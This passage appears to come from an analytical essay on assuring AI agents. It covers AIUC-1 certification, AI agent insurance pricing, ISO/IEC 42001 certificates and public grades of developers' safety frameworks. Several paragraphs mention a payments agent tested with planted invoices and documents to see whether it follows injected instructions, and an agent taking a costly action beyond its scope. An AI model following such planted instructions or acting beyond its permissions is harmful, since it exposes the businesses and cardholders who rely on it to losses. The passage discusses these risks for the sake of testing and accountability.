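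AIUC has a commercial interest in such tests, but it is right that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a company has adequately controlled the agent it built. A certificate for the payments agent would have to cover its permissions, its instructions and the 48-hour hold on payouts.

Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, far more than the 200 planted invoices in the payments company's test. If an agent failed none of 5,000 independent tests, its true failure rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 1 in 1,700, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about six of 10,000 such attacks a year would succeed. If many of the simulations are variations on the same few attacks, the upper limit on the failure rate would be higher.

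Quarterly testing is frequent for a certificate, but a frontier model can change between tests. If the developer updates the model a week after a test, customers could rely on the old version's results for almost three months. AIUC lists a new model version among the changes that should prompt a reassessment, so a buyer should ask whether the seller has retested since the last update, as well as whether the certificate is current.

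The buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A payments company could certify the version of its agent that answers questions and leave out the one that edits code. Zeltser adds that a seller can meet some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

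### What an insurer can price

A certificate under AIUC-1 makes an agent eligible for insurance. AIUC arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and presents it as the first for an AI agent. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers, and that traditional insurers back it.

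Insurance suits losses like these because an insurer can measure them in money and spread them over many customers. With the filter in place, the payments company has about a 4% chance each year of a data leak that would cost €1.2 million. An insurer that accepted those figures would expect to pay out €48,000 a year on average, and would add its own costs and a margin for error to set the premium.

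The agent's action beyond its scope is much harder to insure, since it has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a €500 million loss. If the insurer caps its payout at €10 million, its expected cost is only €20,000 a year. That is less than half its cost for the leak, although the expected harm is about 20 times as large. The insurer would charge the same premium whether the total loss was €10 million or €500 million, because it pays €10 million either way. A policy can therefore have a low premium even when the risk is very large, and most of that risk falls on the shops and cardholders.

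If 300 insured companies use the same frontier model, one faulty update could make all of them claim in the same week. That would be much harder for an insurer to survive than 300 separate accidents spread over ten years. The insurer can limit how many of its customers rely on one model, but this protects the insurer without making the model safer.

AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps their testing honest. In an interview with Fortune (2025), one of them, Rune Kvist, compared their approach to car safety, where independent bodies, not Toyota, run the crash tests. AIUC and its first audit firm, Schellman, say on Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". This is a real incentive, because an insurer that certifies bad agents will eventually pay claims on them.

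AIUC is much less independent than a crash-test laboratory, because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC gains from each new certificate immediately, while claims arrive later and other insurers may bear much of the cost. The founders' argument would be fairly strong if AIUC bore most of each loss itself, so buyers should ask what share it keeps.

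The audit firms have interests too. Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, tells clients that they will work with their auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. This may well produce a better agent, but the auditor then helps judge work it has advised on. The best evidence for AIUC-1 would be insurance claims data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. The standard is probably too new for anyone to have such data.

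### Certificates for a management system

A company can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, from a certification body that an external organisation has accredited. This makes the certifier more independent than under AIUC-1. However, the certificate attests that the company has a working system for managing its AI, with elements such as policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, and not that a model or agent is safe.

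Suppose one certified company has an agent that follows the instructions in 3 of 200 planted documents, and another has an agent that follows them in 150. The standard sets no maximum, so both companies could keep their certificates if they had assessed the risk, recorded it and followed their own procedures. A competent auditor would still ask why the second company had accepted such a result.

Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look for both certificates, since a well-tested agent can get worse in a badly run company. The payments company should also ask any supplier for the latest test results, because the failure rate they report is more useful for the company's register than either certificate.

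### Do grades change what companies do?

Published grades give companies a reason to tailor their frameworks to the criteria. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 then came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that the graders were biased, because a company that knows what graders look for can easily include it. A smaller company may also make ambitious promises more readily if it never expects to build a model that would test them.

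Still, documents matter more now that laws refer to them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. Such fines give developers a reason to make vague promises, but public grades that mark down wording such as "may" and "as appropriate" counter that incentive.

Comparable grades also make omissions visible. A customer reading one framework may not notice that it doesn't state what probability of harm the developer accepts, but a row of twelve scores near zero is hard to miss. The payments company could ask each developer what probability it accepts and who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. If a developer called a commitment impractical, a regulator could point to a competitor that had already made it.

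There is much less evidence that poor grades make companies act more safely. Stelling and colleagues say that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite is about AI developers. Three are about corporate reputation, and the fourth is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, presumably a mistake in the reference list.

Developments since SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 are not encouraging. In August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted publications. In September, Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that oversee its framework and dropped a numerical example from its threshold for AI research. These changes may reflect a better understanding of the problem or affect only what the companies publish, but neither company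 clearly explained them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main stated reason was that it worried about falling behind if it slowed down alone. A grade does little to offset that worry. In the framework study, the criterion on pausing is worth 3.25 of 100 points, and Anthropic had earned half of them. Losing those 1.6 points would have put it just behind OpenAI, if nothing else in its policy had changed. In the index, Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place after dropping the pledge.

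Of the eight companies graded in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, four got worse grades in the later edition, three stayed the same and only Meta improved, from D to D+. The institute credits Meta with a framework that gives more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats. It links the industry's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so Meta's improvement may not be a response to its earlier D. The two editions also differ slightly in their indicators and experts.

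There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer changing a safety practice because of a poor grade. The institute's recommendations would make it possible to recognise one. It has asked OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to establish an executive risk officer and an independent audit. If either company made the recommended change before a law required it, and the change then led to a delayed release, that would be far better evidence that grades affect safety practices than a higher grade in the next edition.
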